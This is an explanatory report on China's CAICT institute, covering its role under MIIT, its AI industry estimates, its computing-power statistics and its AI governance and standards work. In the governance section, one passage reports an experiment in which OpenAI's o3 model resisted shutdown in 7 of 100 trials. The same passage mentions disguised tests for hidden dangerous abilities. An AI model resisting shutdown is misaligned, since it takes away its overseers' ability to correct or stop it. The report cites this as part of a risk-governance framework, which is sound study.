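# The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Chinese AI and Compute Policy

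## What CAICT is and where it sits in the Chinese government

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a state research institute in Beijing. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates Chinese industry and telecommunications. Its staff study technologies such as 5G, cloud computing and artificial intelligence. They also write technical standards, test equipment and AI models, estimate the size of China's digital industries, and help ministries draft policy. The figures that officials and newspapers give for China's AI industry often come from CAICT.

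CAICT matters because it works for both the regulator and the regulated companies, but it cannot issue regulations itself. Companies have no legal duty to follow its papers, and ministries can ignore its advice.

### Origins, size and income

CAICT gives 1957 as its founding year in its profile at GSA, a trade association of mobile equipment suppliers. It began as the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. According to its entry at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, it became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and passed to MIIT in 2008, the year of that ministry's creation. People in the industry still sometimes used its older English name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research (CATR), when a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy profiled it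 in DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018). (A different body has the same founding year and a very similar early name: the Academy of Telecommunications Technology, now the Datang group, which the Beijing Municipal Government, in *Academy of Telecommunications Technology*, also dates to 1957.)

Telecommunications is now only part of CAICT's work. Its service catalogue, *产品服务导册* (2021), has 38 numbered headings, including satellites, smart mines, schooling and telephone fraud, but gives no headcount or accounts. The academy has specialised units, such as the Internet Law Research Center and an institute for the industrial internet. According to CAICT's *Institute of Industrial Internet & Internet of Things*, the institute dates from the end of 2018 and also runs network infrastructure. The academy also has companies, including a subsidiary in Baoding, a city near Beijing, whose profile on the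 recruitment site Zhaopin lists test centres for 5G and connected cars and a base for making instruments.

Testing is a business for CAICT as well as a public service. CAICT tests under the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs, according to the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*. The 2021 catalogue lists tests for China's compulsory product certification, tests for access to the telecommunications network, and various commissioned tests, alongside consulting for local governments and companies. It gives no prices or revenue figures, so the split between state and customer money remains unknown.

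In the same catalogue, CAICT describes itself as the only platform in China that covers the whole chain from research and standards to testing, certification and industry promotion. A company that commissions a test may therefore be dealing with the body that helped write the standard and that also advises the company's regulator. This has practical advantages, since the people who write a standard know how to test for it, but it also gives CAICT a reason to favour standards that need a lot of testing. The catalogue contains no evidence that this incentive has distorted any particular standard.

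### What CAICT can do, and where its authority stops

The 5G trials are an example of CAICT's technical role. In 2013 MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state's economic planner) and the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the IMT-2020 Promotion Group, headed by CAICT, to develop 5G. The group ran trials to check whether equipment met performance and other technical standards, and finished the third phase in mid-2018. According to DigiChina, MIIT oversaw the trials and CAICT was a key technical certifier.

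CAICT plays a similar role in cybersecurity reviews, in which the state examines network products and services under the Cybersecurity Law. It is one of the outside technical organisations certified to take part, and its experts also contributed to the law.

The academy comes closest to making rules through its drafting work. In its 2021 catalogue, it claims to have taken the lead since 2013 in "supporting the drafting" (牵头支撑起草) of 17 national documents and 112 ministry documents. Nine of the 17 came from the State Council, China's cabinet, and eight from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. In the catalogue's AI entry, the academy claims to have supported the State Council's AI development plan and MIIT's three-year AI action plan. The Chinese phrase is loose enough to cover both writing most of a text and supplying a background study, so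 the 129 documents are better evidence that the academy had access to the drafting process than that it wrote the texts.

Legal authority rests with the ministry. *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022) lists MIIT's official duties, which include drafting laws and regulations, making rules, and setting technical specifications and standards for industry. A CAICT draft takes effect only when MIIT or another competent authority issues it. The academy's more operational work also depends on the authority of others. For example, the platforms in its catalogue include MIIT's emergency command system for cybersecurity and a system for checking the registration details of telephone users.

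### Neighbours and rivals

MIIT shares AI policy with several other agencies, and the division of responsibilities has changed over time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees the registration of public generative AI services. According to MIIT's budget document, a reorganisation under a 2015 notice transferred responsibility for promoting "informatization" (the spread of digital systems through government and the economy) and coordinating network information security from MIIT to CAC. MIIT kept responsibility for telecommunications networks, managing the internet industry and assessing the security of new technologies.

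In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US National Intelligence University monograph with information up to the end of 2020, Uber found that the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated AI strategy and academic research, while MIIT used its think tanks and industry alliances to coordinate the testing and deployment of applications. On that account, CAICT is one of the main bodies MIIT uses for this coordination.

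The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, is largely responsible for data policy. At a conference in Beijing in December 2026, its deputy head, Xia Bing, described work with 140 pilot organisations and a national network for data labelling, while MIIT's plans concerned chips, algorithms and factories (Wang, Sun and Du, 2026, *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*, for the state broadcaster CCTV). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is responsible for safety standards for generative AI services, and CAICT experts sit on key working groups in the committee.

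CAICT also has competitors under its own ministry. CCID, another institute directly under MIIT, reported more than 2,600 staff, 19 research institutes, a software testing centre and 20 controlled companies in its recruitment notice *中国电子信息产业发展研究院2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025). Like CAICT, it sells consulting, testing and certification. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) overlaps with CAICT in standards work and publishes its own papers, such as the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). CESI presented its *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) in July 2025, but MIIT chose CAICT to host the secretariat of MIIT/TC1, the ministry's technical committee for AI standards.

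### White papers, reports and the word anquan

In 2018, CAICT had recently published white papers on big data, blockchain, cybersecurity and AI. DigiChina found substantial technical detail in them, but also saw "an effort by MIIT to assert a role" in fields where competing parts of the party-state were setting standards and strategy. This is an outside interpretation, and no official admits to such a motive in DigiChina's profile. The motive is plausible, though, because MIIT had lost duties to CAC only a few years before.

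The most formal publications are in the academy's numbered series, some titled "white paper" and others "research report". Number 202516 is CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (January 2026), a survey of the AI industry. In the preface, the writers acknowledge their limited time and knowledge and invite readers to correct them. Because such papers carry the academy's name on the cover, they are the best guide to CAICT's own position.

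CAICT's individual institutes also publish. The industrial internet institute released a study of data services that month, according to GMT8 Press' *China Institute of Information and Communications Research Institute (CAICT) publishes "Research Report* (2026). Such a study is the work of a specialist department, and it would be rash to read it as ministry policy. CAICT staff also work on joint reports. CAICT's Wei Kai and John Higgins of an international AI governance association co-led the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), on AI standards around the world, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Nokia's Shanghai venture and many other organisations. The report helps show which companies CAICT can bring together, but it has too many contributors for a given sentence to be attributed to CAICT, let alone to MIIT.

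None of these publications has legal force. The government's position is set out in documents that government bodies issue, such as the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT published jointly with CAC's office and other agencies.

The word *anquan* (安全) in the papers is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security", and translators into English must choose between them. DigiChina's short profile uses both, with "AI safety" for one white paper and "Big Data Security" for another. CAICT's 2021 catalogue uses *anquan* for defence against hackers, data protection, supply chain security and the prevention of accidents at work. MIIT's *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, the founding plan for its AI standards committee, puts risk identification, ethics, data security and information security under a single heading of *anquan* governance.

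CAICT itself chose the word "safety" for the English name of its model tests, the AI Safety Benchmark. Western readers may associate "AI safety" with the loss of control over advanced systems, but a CAICT paper with that term in its title may discuss leaked data, so readers can't tell from the title alone which meaning is intended.

### The 1.2 trillion yuan estimate

On 3 August 2026 CAICT announced that China's AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, up 40 percent from the year before. The technology site IT Home reported the figure that evening, crediting CAICT, in *中国信通院：2025 年我国人工智能产业规模超 1.2 万亿元，同比增长 40%* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua also credited CAICT in an English report the next day, which China Daily published as *China's AI industry tops 1.2t yuan in 2025, up 40%* (2026).

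The headline number was already eight months old. CAICT had forecast it at an industry forum, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025), and repeated the forecast in its January 2026 report. Both forecasts were for the "core" AI industry. The August version was an estimate rather than a forecast and omitted the word "core".

The 1.2 trillion yuan figure was back by 2 December, when Wang and colleagues reported for CCTV that the core industry "currently" exceeded that amount. They mentioned neither CAICT nor the year 2025. A week earlier, an MIIT official, Yao Jia, had given a newer figure of more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. Wang and Cao (2026) reported in *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* that this figure came from "calculations", but did not say who had done them. Yao's count of more than 6,600 companies matches the one CAICT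 published in August, so CAICT may well have done these calculations too.

For its estimate, CAICT divides the industry into three layers. The 2024 amounts below come from TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025), and the 2025 growth rates and shares come from China Daily.

| Layer | 2024, billion yuan | Growth in 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 309.9 | 59% | 38% |
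| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | 7% |
| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | 55% |

The labels resemble those in the Chinese text of MIIT's 2024 guidelines, where the foundation layer is mainly computing power, algorithms and data, frameworks are the tools for building models, and the application layer is the use of AI in particular industries.

Applying the 2025 growth rates to the 2024 amounts gives a total of about 1.275 trillion yuan, matching the reported 40 percent increase, and shares within about a percentage point of the published ones. CAICT therefore probably used the same broad definitions in both years. The application layer accounts for more than half the total, and TechNode reported that AI smartphones, computers and connected vehicles drove it in 2024. Its size must depend heavily on how much of the price of a phone or a car counts as AI, but press reports of the August announcement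 gave no rule for that.

Double counting is another possible problem. TechNode described the 2024 amounts for the foundation layer as revenue. If CAICT adds up revenue across all three layers, it could count the same yuan more than once, for example when an app developer pays a cloud company and the cloud company spends that money on chips. About half of the increase in 2025 came from the foundation layer, where double counting matters most.

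Shanghai and CAICT probably define the AI industry differently. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, which would be more than two fifths of CAICT's national total. CAICT lists the leading regions as Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong. If that list is in order of size, Beijing and Guangdong are each at least as large as Shanghai, and by the city's figure the three together would total at least 1.65 trillion yuan, well above CAICT's figure for the whole country.

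*Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) describes an "urgent need" to clarify what statistics on the AI industry should cover. According to China Daily, CAICT has already led the drafting of two industry standards for use in statistics and policy-making, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies. Common definitions would make figures like Shanghai's easier to compare with the national one, though CAICT, which publishes the national count, will also have led the drafting of the definitions behind it.

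## How CAICT measures China's computing power and data centres

CAICT's estimates of China's computing power are easier to check than its figures for the AI industry, because the academy published its method for the former in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021).

CAICT measures computing power in FLOPS, the number of floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) that a machine can do per second. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. A figure in FLOPS means little without the number format, because computers can store a number in 64, 32 or 16 bits (FP64, FP32 and FP16), and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Supercomputer rankings use FP64, while FP16 is often precise enough for AI. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32, and at 312 trillion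 in FP16 on the circuits it designed for AI.

### From shipments to a national total

CAICT estimates China's total computing power from server sales rather than by surveying data centres. It takes the number of servers sold in China from the market research firms IDC and Gartner, and assumes that a server lasts six years. For each of the last six years, it multiplies the number of servers shipped by their average performance, then adds the six results to get "basic" computing power. It does the same calculation for accelerator chips to get "intelligent" computing power. It then adds supercomputers, using published rankings and manufacturers' data, and converts everything to FP32. The total leaves out personal computers, phones and small devices at the edge of the network.

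The formula for a single server is:

server computing power = processor chips × FP32 operations per clock cycle × clock rate × cores

Suppose a server has two chips, each with 32 cores running at 2.5 GHz, and each core does 32 operations per cycle. Then the formula gives 2 × 32 × 2.5 billion × 32, or 5.12 trillion operations per second, and about 195,000 such servers make 1 EFLOPS. CAICT equates 1 EFLOPS with 250,000 mainstream dual-processor servers, or 4 trillion operations per second each. The formula gives the same result if each chip has 25 cores instead of 32, so CAICT's figure is reasonable for the servers of the time. But the formula gives a theoretical peak, which assumes every core does as much as it can in every cycle, and it counts a server in a warehouse the same as one in use.

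By this method, China had 135 EFLOPS of computing power in 2020, up 55 percent in a year, of which 77 were basic, 56 intelligent and 2 from supercomputers. The world had 429 EFLOPS, of which 313 were basic, 107 intelligent and 9 from supercomputers. China had 31 percent of the world total and the United States had 36 percent.

In intelligent computing, however, CAICT gave China 52 percent of the world total and the United States 19 percent. I would not rely on those shares, which changed a lot in two years. The 2023 edition of the white paper put China at 39 percent and the United States at 31 percent for 2022. Between the two estimates, CAICT switched from counting accelerator chips to counting whole AI servers, so the shift may not reflect any change in data centres.

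The conversion to FP32 is another weak point. The 2023 edition attributes 178.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power to about 820,000 AI servers, or roughly 218 trillion operations per second each. A server with eight A100 chips would reach only 156 trillion at Nvidia's ordinary FP32 rating, and many of the servers sold since 2017 must have been older or smaller. CAICT therefore probably converts FP16 figures by a rule of its own, which neither edition gives.

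### The provincial index and the GDP claim

The 2021 paper also ranks 31 provinces on an index with three dimensions and eight indicators:

- **Scale:** the capacity of servers, AI accelerators and supercomputers.
- **Environment:** internet bandwidth between provinces, 5G coverage and spending on IT.
- **Application:** mobile internet traffic and "industry digitalization", the value that digital products add in other industries.

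Experts set the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, a technique for turning judgements of relative importance into numbers. The paper's table of indicators does not include the weights, so outsiders cannot recompute the index. CAICT scores each province out of 100 on each indicator by comparing the current value with a target for five years later. The targets also depend on expert judgement, so a province's score can change because the experts revise a target. Some indicators are cruder than their names suggest. "5G coverage", for example, is the number of 5G base stations divided by the number of 4G base stations.

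Guangdong ranked first for 2020, followed by Beijing, Jiangsu, Shanghai, Shandong and Zhejiang, and all six scored above 40. Beijing ranked first for computing capacity alone, followed by Guangdong and Shanghai, and all three had more than 15 EFLOPS.

CAICT compared the index with provincial GDP and concluded that GDP "grows by approximately RMB 129.3 billion" for every extra point. This is a correlation between provinces, and much of it comes from how CAICT built the index. Provinces with more people and industry have more mobile traffic and IT spending whether or not they build data centres. Including industry digitalization is a bigger problem because it is part of GDP. CAICT put it at 31.2 percent of national GDP in 2020.

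CAICT has since published a better estimate in a September 2025 report on the "computing power economy". It used data on 336 cities from 2017 to 2022 and controlled for population, investment, trade and several other variables. CAICT found that a 1 percent increase in computing power was associated with a 0.0426 percent increase in GDP.

For a province with an index of 40 and a GDP of 4 trillion yuan, one more point is a 2.5 percent rise in the index, which goes with 129.3 billion yuan of extra GDP under the 2021 claim. Under the 2025 estimate, 2.5 percent more computing power goes with about 4.3 billion yuan, roughly a thirtieth as much. The comparison is rough, because the index covers more than computing power and because some of the controls, such as retail sales, overlap with GDP and may hide part of the effect. Even so, the 129.3 billion figure seems a poor guide to what a province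 would gain by building data centres. The 2025 estimate does not prove causation either, since cities may build data centres because they are growing.

CAICT repeated the claim in the 2023 edition, with a figure of 128.5 billion yuan per point. It attributed the weaker effect since 2021 to factors including diminishing returns, delays before new capacity produces economic gains, and the pandemic. But by then the index had five dimensions and 16 indicators, so a point no longer measured the same thing as in the first paper.

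### Why the published totals conflict

The same CAICT paper gives two national totals for 2022. The shipment method produces a total of 302 EFLOPS. The other total, which CAICT credits to MIIT, is 180 EFLOPS and covers "infrastructure", meaning data centres, AI computing centres and supercomputing centres.

Most of the gap probably comes from AI servers. Data centres had more than 20 million servers in use, close to the 20.91 million general servers shipped in six years. If the servers in both groups were alike, those in data centres would supply about 115 of the 180 EFLOPS. That leaves about 65 EFLOPS for AI and supercomputing, compared with 182 in the shipment count. Companies may keep many AI servers outside the centres that officials survey, or the computing power of AI chips may be converted differently in the two counts.

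A more confusing break came in early 2025. MIIT had put intelligent computing power at 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, and the figure for March 2025 was 748. The two figures are not comparable. CAICT labels the 748 as FP16 and says capacity had grown by an average of 49 percent a year over the previous five years, which implies roughly 100 EFLOPS in early 2020. Since China had already passed 90 EFLOPS on the FP16 basis about five years earlier, the 2024 figure must use a different basis, almost certainly the old FP32 one.

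The switch to FP16 can explain a jump of this size. It would require chips to be about eight times faster in FP16 than in the earlier format, and the A100, an AI chip, is 16 times faster. But without figures in both formats for the same date, it is impossible to rule out that officials also began counting more centres.

Later figures use the new scale. Xinhua, citing the National Data Administration's annual review, reported that intelligent computing power had reached 1.59 million PFLOPS (FP16), or 1,590 EFLOPS, by the end of 2025. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English account from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, gives the same figure but omits the FP16 label.

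There are two official figures for China's computing power in mid-2026. MIIT officials gave 2,185 EFLOPS at a press conference on 20 July. In August, Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June, up 50.9 percent in six months, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

| Date | EFLOPS | What it covers | Format | Given by |
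|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 135 | All types, from shipments | FP32 | CAICT |
| 2022 | 302 | All types, from shipments | FP32 | CAICT |
| 2022 | 180 | All types, in computing centres | Probably FP32 | MIIT |
| End of 2024 | 90 | Intelligent only | Probably FP32 | MIIT |
| March 2025 | 748 | Intelligent only | FP16 | CAICT |
| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent only | FP16 | CAICT and MIIT |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent only | FP16 | National Data Administration |
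| Mid-2026 | 2,185 | Intelligent only | Probably FP16 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | Intelligent only | Probably FP16 | National Institute of Data Development |

The two figures for mid-2026 differ by almost 10 percent, so the agencies may be counting different things. The total seems to have doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590, but the first figure came from CAICT and MIIT and the second from the National Data Administration, so part of the increase may be due to the change of source.

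Regional figures have the same problem. CAICT cites a National Data Administration figure of 215.5 EFLOPS for the eight national computing hubs in early 2025, 80.8 percent of it intelligent computing. That is about 174 EFLOPS, or 23 percent of the national 748. Yet Hu put the hubs' share at nearly 90 percent in mid-2026. Construction alone could hardly explain such a rise in 15 months.

Jiangsu is another example. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports that the province had 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of 2025, but does not specify the numerical format. If the figure is in FP16, Jiangsu had about 4 percent of the national total, although CAICT had ranked it second for infrastructure in 2022, with at least 9 percent. So Jiangsu may well still be counting in FP32.

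### Plans, targets and CAICT's part in them

CAICT's 2021 white paper, published in September, cites two government plans from earlier that year as reasons for creating the index. In May, four agencies, including MIIT, issued a plan for a network of national computing hubs, linked to the "eastern data, western compute" project to build capacity in the west, where land and power are cheaper. In July, MIIT issued a three-year plan for data centres.

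Two years later, CAICT's figures influenced policy in turn. MIIT and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35 percent of it intelligent. The yearly targets were 220, 260 and 300. They rise in steps of 40 from the 180 EFLOPS that CAICT's 2023 edition gives for infrastructure in 2022, so the planners almost certainly started from that count. By the shipment count, China had already passed 300 EFLOPS in 2022, and 59 percent was intelligent. CAICT credits the 180 to MIIT, but the appendix to its index describes the infrastructure data as mainly CAICT's own statistics.

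The action plan's glossary also resembles the 2021 paper. Both equate 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 2 million notebook computers. The plan's third equivalent is 500,000 server processors, and the paper's is 250,000 dual-processor servers, which contain the same number of processors. The plan's drafters probably took these equivalents from CAICT, though both could have used an older source. The plan does not name CAICT as a drafter.

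The plan also requires CAICT to keep publishing the China Composite Computing Power Index, a separate index that covers storage and networks as well as computing. MIIT later used figures from this index. At a conference in August 2025, vice-minister Xiong Jijun announced 788 EFLOPS and 10.85 million racks, according to the news site Huanqiu (2025). CAICT's November 2025 report on AI computing centres gives the same two numbers and credits them to its 2025 composite index.

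The March 2025 figure of 748 EFLOPS cannot be meaningfully compared with the 300 EFLOPS target because the two use different formats. It appears to be two and a half times the target, even though it excludes ordinary servers. The figure of 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 is a fairer test. The plan's targets for that year imply 78 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power (30 percent of 260), so China was somewhat ahead of schedule.

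CAICT has a more explicit role in MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), which launched a competition to develop 22 computing technologies by 2026. The notice names CAICT as "technical support unit" and lists a telephone number for it. MIIT selects the participants and will commission "third-party professional institutions" to evaluate their results. The notice does not specify whether CAICT can be one of these institutions.

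### Racks, power and idle capacity

CAICT and MIIT also count data centres in racks. A "standard rack" is an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so one cabinet of AI servers can count as many racks. China had more than 6.5 million standard racks in use at the end of 2022 and more than 13.73 million at the end of 2025. Racks counted as "in use" may still be empty, and on average only 58 percent held equipment in 2022. The 2023 action plan called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where that share was below 50 percent.

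The usual measure of energy efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity consumption divided by the consumption of its computing equipment. The national average in mid-2025 was 1.42, so for every 100 units of electricity used by the equipment, another 42 went to cooling and other overheads. PUE does not measure useful work, so a centre can have an excellent PUE even when its servers are idle for lack of customers.

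CAICT's electricity estimate gives a rough indication of how much of the racks' power capacity is used. CAICT put data centre consumption in 2024 at 166 billion kilowatt-hours, or 1.68 percent of the national total. That is an average load of about 19 gigawatts, of which about 13 gigawatts would reach the computing equipment at a PUE of 1.42. The 10.43 million racks of March 2025 could supply 26 gigawatts. The equipment was therefore drawing roughly half of what the racks could supply, though servers rarely draw their full rated power even when busy.

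CAICT also rates individual centres and publishes lists of model AI computing centres. It gave its five-star rating to a cluster of more than 10,000 of Baidu's Kunlun chips, the first cluster of that size using Chinese chips to receive it. CAICT's report presents the rating as an achievement but gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how demanding the test was.

The same November 2025 report contains CAICT's frankest criticism of the building boom. CAICT found that use of AI computing centres varied widely, and said that those led by local governments and state investment companies in particular needed to deliver more value. It also described a habit of emphasising construction over operation. CAICT sells consulting to local governments, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems. But the report gives no national rate of use, and most of its examples are successes, such as a centre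 in Ningbo with more than 80 percent of its capacity in use. It is therefore better evidence of uneven use than of any particular level of waste.

Even a busy cluster runs well below its rated peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. CAICT's survey of industry practice found that using 40 to 50 percent of theoretical capacity in training is considered good. A 1 EFLOPS cluster that has work half the time, and runs at 40 percent of its peak while working, averages 0.2 EFLOPS, but the national total still counts it as 1 EFLOPS.

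The national total is also hard to interpret because it adds together centres suited to different work. According to CAICT, training the largest models takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, while centres of around 100 PFLOPS are suitable for adapting smaller models or running finished ones. Ten centres of that size add 1 EFLOPS to the total, but a developer cannot simply use them as one large cluster. In a technical trial, however, China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at more than 95 percent of single-cluster efficiency.

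In its September 2025 report, CAICT acknowledged that the government had long lacked a clear count of computing resources because traditional statistics could not keep up with growth. It presented a national registration platform as the remedy. In an April 2026 report on computing services, CAICT still listed poor matching of supply and demand among the industry's constraints, along with network bottlenecks and the difficulty of combining different chips in different places.

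## How CAICT turns governance papers into standards and industry pledges

CAICT's papers on AI governance have no legal force, but CAICT also leads work on technical standards, drafts pledges for companies to sign and advises companies on ministry rules. Throughout this work, it calls for AI companies to have a team responsible for managing risk and a fixed procedure for doing so. CAICT recommends this in its 2026 governance framework, is leading work on an industry standard for it, and made it the first promise in its AI Safety Commitments.

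### From trustworthy AI to a framework for companies

CAICT set out its general principles in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it wrote with JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of the e-commerce company JD. Under these principles, a trustworthy system is reliable, controllable, transparent and explainable. It also protects data, makes clear who is responsible for what, and treats different groups of people fairly.

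The paper advises companies to build these principles into their products. It recommends techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data from several owners without pooling the data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individual records. It also recommends more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence.

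Little of this was new. In MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), Matt Sheehan found that the principles matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and were close to the OECD's. He saw more promise in the emphasis on testing. In April 2021, three months before its paper came out, CAICT had launched a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited companies to submit products.

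CAICT lists the white paper among the foundations of its later safety framework, which it published in *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (January 2026). The framework sets out management and technical measures across three stages in the life of an AI system. The table gives some of the main measures.

| | Development | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Set safety goals and acceptable levels of risk; assess the system's likely impact | Test the configuration and added data before launch; keep sensitive systems on local servers | Build risk checks into daily work; complete the required safety assessment and registration |
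| Technical | Filter training data; train the model to refuse harmful requests; attack it in tests | Secure the cloud servers and code; install filters for harmful requests | Control access; watermark output; monitor for incidents and emotional dependence |

Across all three stages, CAICT wants companies to have a specialist team, regular audits and written rules that senior managers approve. A company would assess a product's effects on individuals, organisations, society and the state when the project starts, and reassess the risks after any major change.

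CAICT's example of the technical side is the Postal Savings Bank of China, which uses a list of sensitive words and a small language model to screen messages to and from its customer service system.

The framework is a useful checklist, but the report gives little evidence of how much each measure reduces harm. Most of its examples describe what a company has installed without giving results. CAICT is franker about the obstacles, saying that developers struggle to turn abstract principles into practice, that companies building on someone else's model cannot inspect its training data, and that a small safety department has trouble coordinating a large corporation.

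The report also covers more extreme risks, though most of its advice concerns ordinary commercial products. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and it recommends disguised tests for hidden dangerous abilities. CAICT warns that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice, and cites an October 2025 statement by scientists on the risks.

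Companies and officials both contributed to this work. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and two state telecoms companies, among others, for their help. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated part of a slide version in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* and reported that its four authors were affiliated with CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

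### How a recommendation becomes a standard

China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, distinguishes several kinds of standards:

- National standards apply across the country and can be mandatory or recommended.
- Industry standards come from a ministry and are always recommended.
- Group standards come from associations and industry alliances, whose members agree to use them.

Only a mandatory national standard binds companies directly, but a recommended standard can bind them indirectly, for example if a regulation cites it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a company publicly declares that its product meets it.

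CAICT's risk management project is an industry standard, 人工智能 安全治理 系统风险管理能力要求 (roughly, "AI safety governance: requirements for system risk management capability"). It will set requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls throughout an AI system's life. Even after MIIT issues the standard, companies will not have to follow it unless something else, such as a contract, requires them to.

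An industry standard normally starts as a proposal. Once the ministry accepts the project, a lead organisation drafts the text with companies and other institutes, collects comments and submits the draft to expert review. The ministry then approves and publishes it. CAICT can take part at every stage except final approval. Its papers supply the concepts, its staff propose and draft standards, and its laboratories can later test for compliance with them.

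In January 2026 the risk management standard was near the start of this process. CAICT said only that it had "led the launch of the project" (牵头立项), not that the text was finished or that MIIT had approved it. The word "capability" in the title suggests that assessors may later compare a company's team, documents and procedures with the requirements. CAICT already sells assessments of this kind.

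### CAICT's role in three standards bodies

CAICT has its strongest formal position in MIIT/TC1, the ministry's AI standards committee, because it hosts the secretariat. A secretariat usually handles proposals, arranges meetings and circulates drafts, so it can influence which projects move quickly. If the risk management project goes through MIIT/TC1, CAICT will be its main sponsor and will also host the secretariat of the committee considering it.

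In July 2025 MIIT/TC1 published a guide to building a system of AI safety governance standards for the industries that MIIT regulates. The guide is a plan for which standards to write and how they fit together, so companies cannot be certified against it. It is useful to CAICT because a proposed standard is more likely to succeed if it fills a gap in the plan.

CAICT has less control over the standard that matters most to providers of public chatbots. The cybersecurity committee TC260 first published its safety requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and they became a recommended national standard in 2025. The 2024 version requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Although the standard is formally voluntary, providers can't easily ignore it because they need to pass a safety assessment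 to register with CAC.

CAICT's experts on TC260 working groups can help shape drafts, but CAC is the most influential agency there. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee as CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI safety without issuing new binding rules. TC260 has also moved into ethics. In May 2026 it issued guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which it called a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

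The third body is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose technical recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. MIIT represents China there, and CAICT supplies experts to the study groups that draft recommendations. CAICT's January 2026 report describes a July 2025 ITU workshop on securing AI agents and verifying their identity. An ITU recommendation can help Chinese companies abroad and give a domestic proposal more credibility, but other countries' delegates can block or change what CAICT's experts propose.

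### The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

CAICT also works through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), where it can bring companies together without waiting for a standards committee. MIIT, CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology led the group of institutions that founded AIIA in October 2017. CAICT runs AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general.

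The most detailed outside study is *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It examines 567 members on a list from March 2020. Of these, 511 were companies, from Alibaba and Huawei to obscure start-ups, and most of the rest were academic institutions and government bodies.

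By February 2026, AIIA had grown to 1,439 members and 45 working groups, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. In 2025, AIIA held 223 events and published 58 technical specifications. These work much like group standards, in that companies can adopt them quickly but are not required to.

Members gain contacts, training and a say in AIIA's papers and specifications, and a few also receive money. According to Luong and Arnold, the start-up iDeepWise won AIIA's medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund.

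The paper concludes that the state plays a dominant role in AIIA. State-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair positions but made up only 9 percent of ordinary members. The paper acknowledges that state-owned companies do not follow every order from above, so these shares are weaker evidence of state control than the founding agencies and the subsidies.

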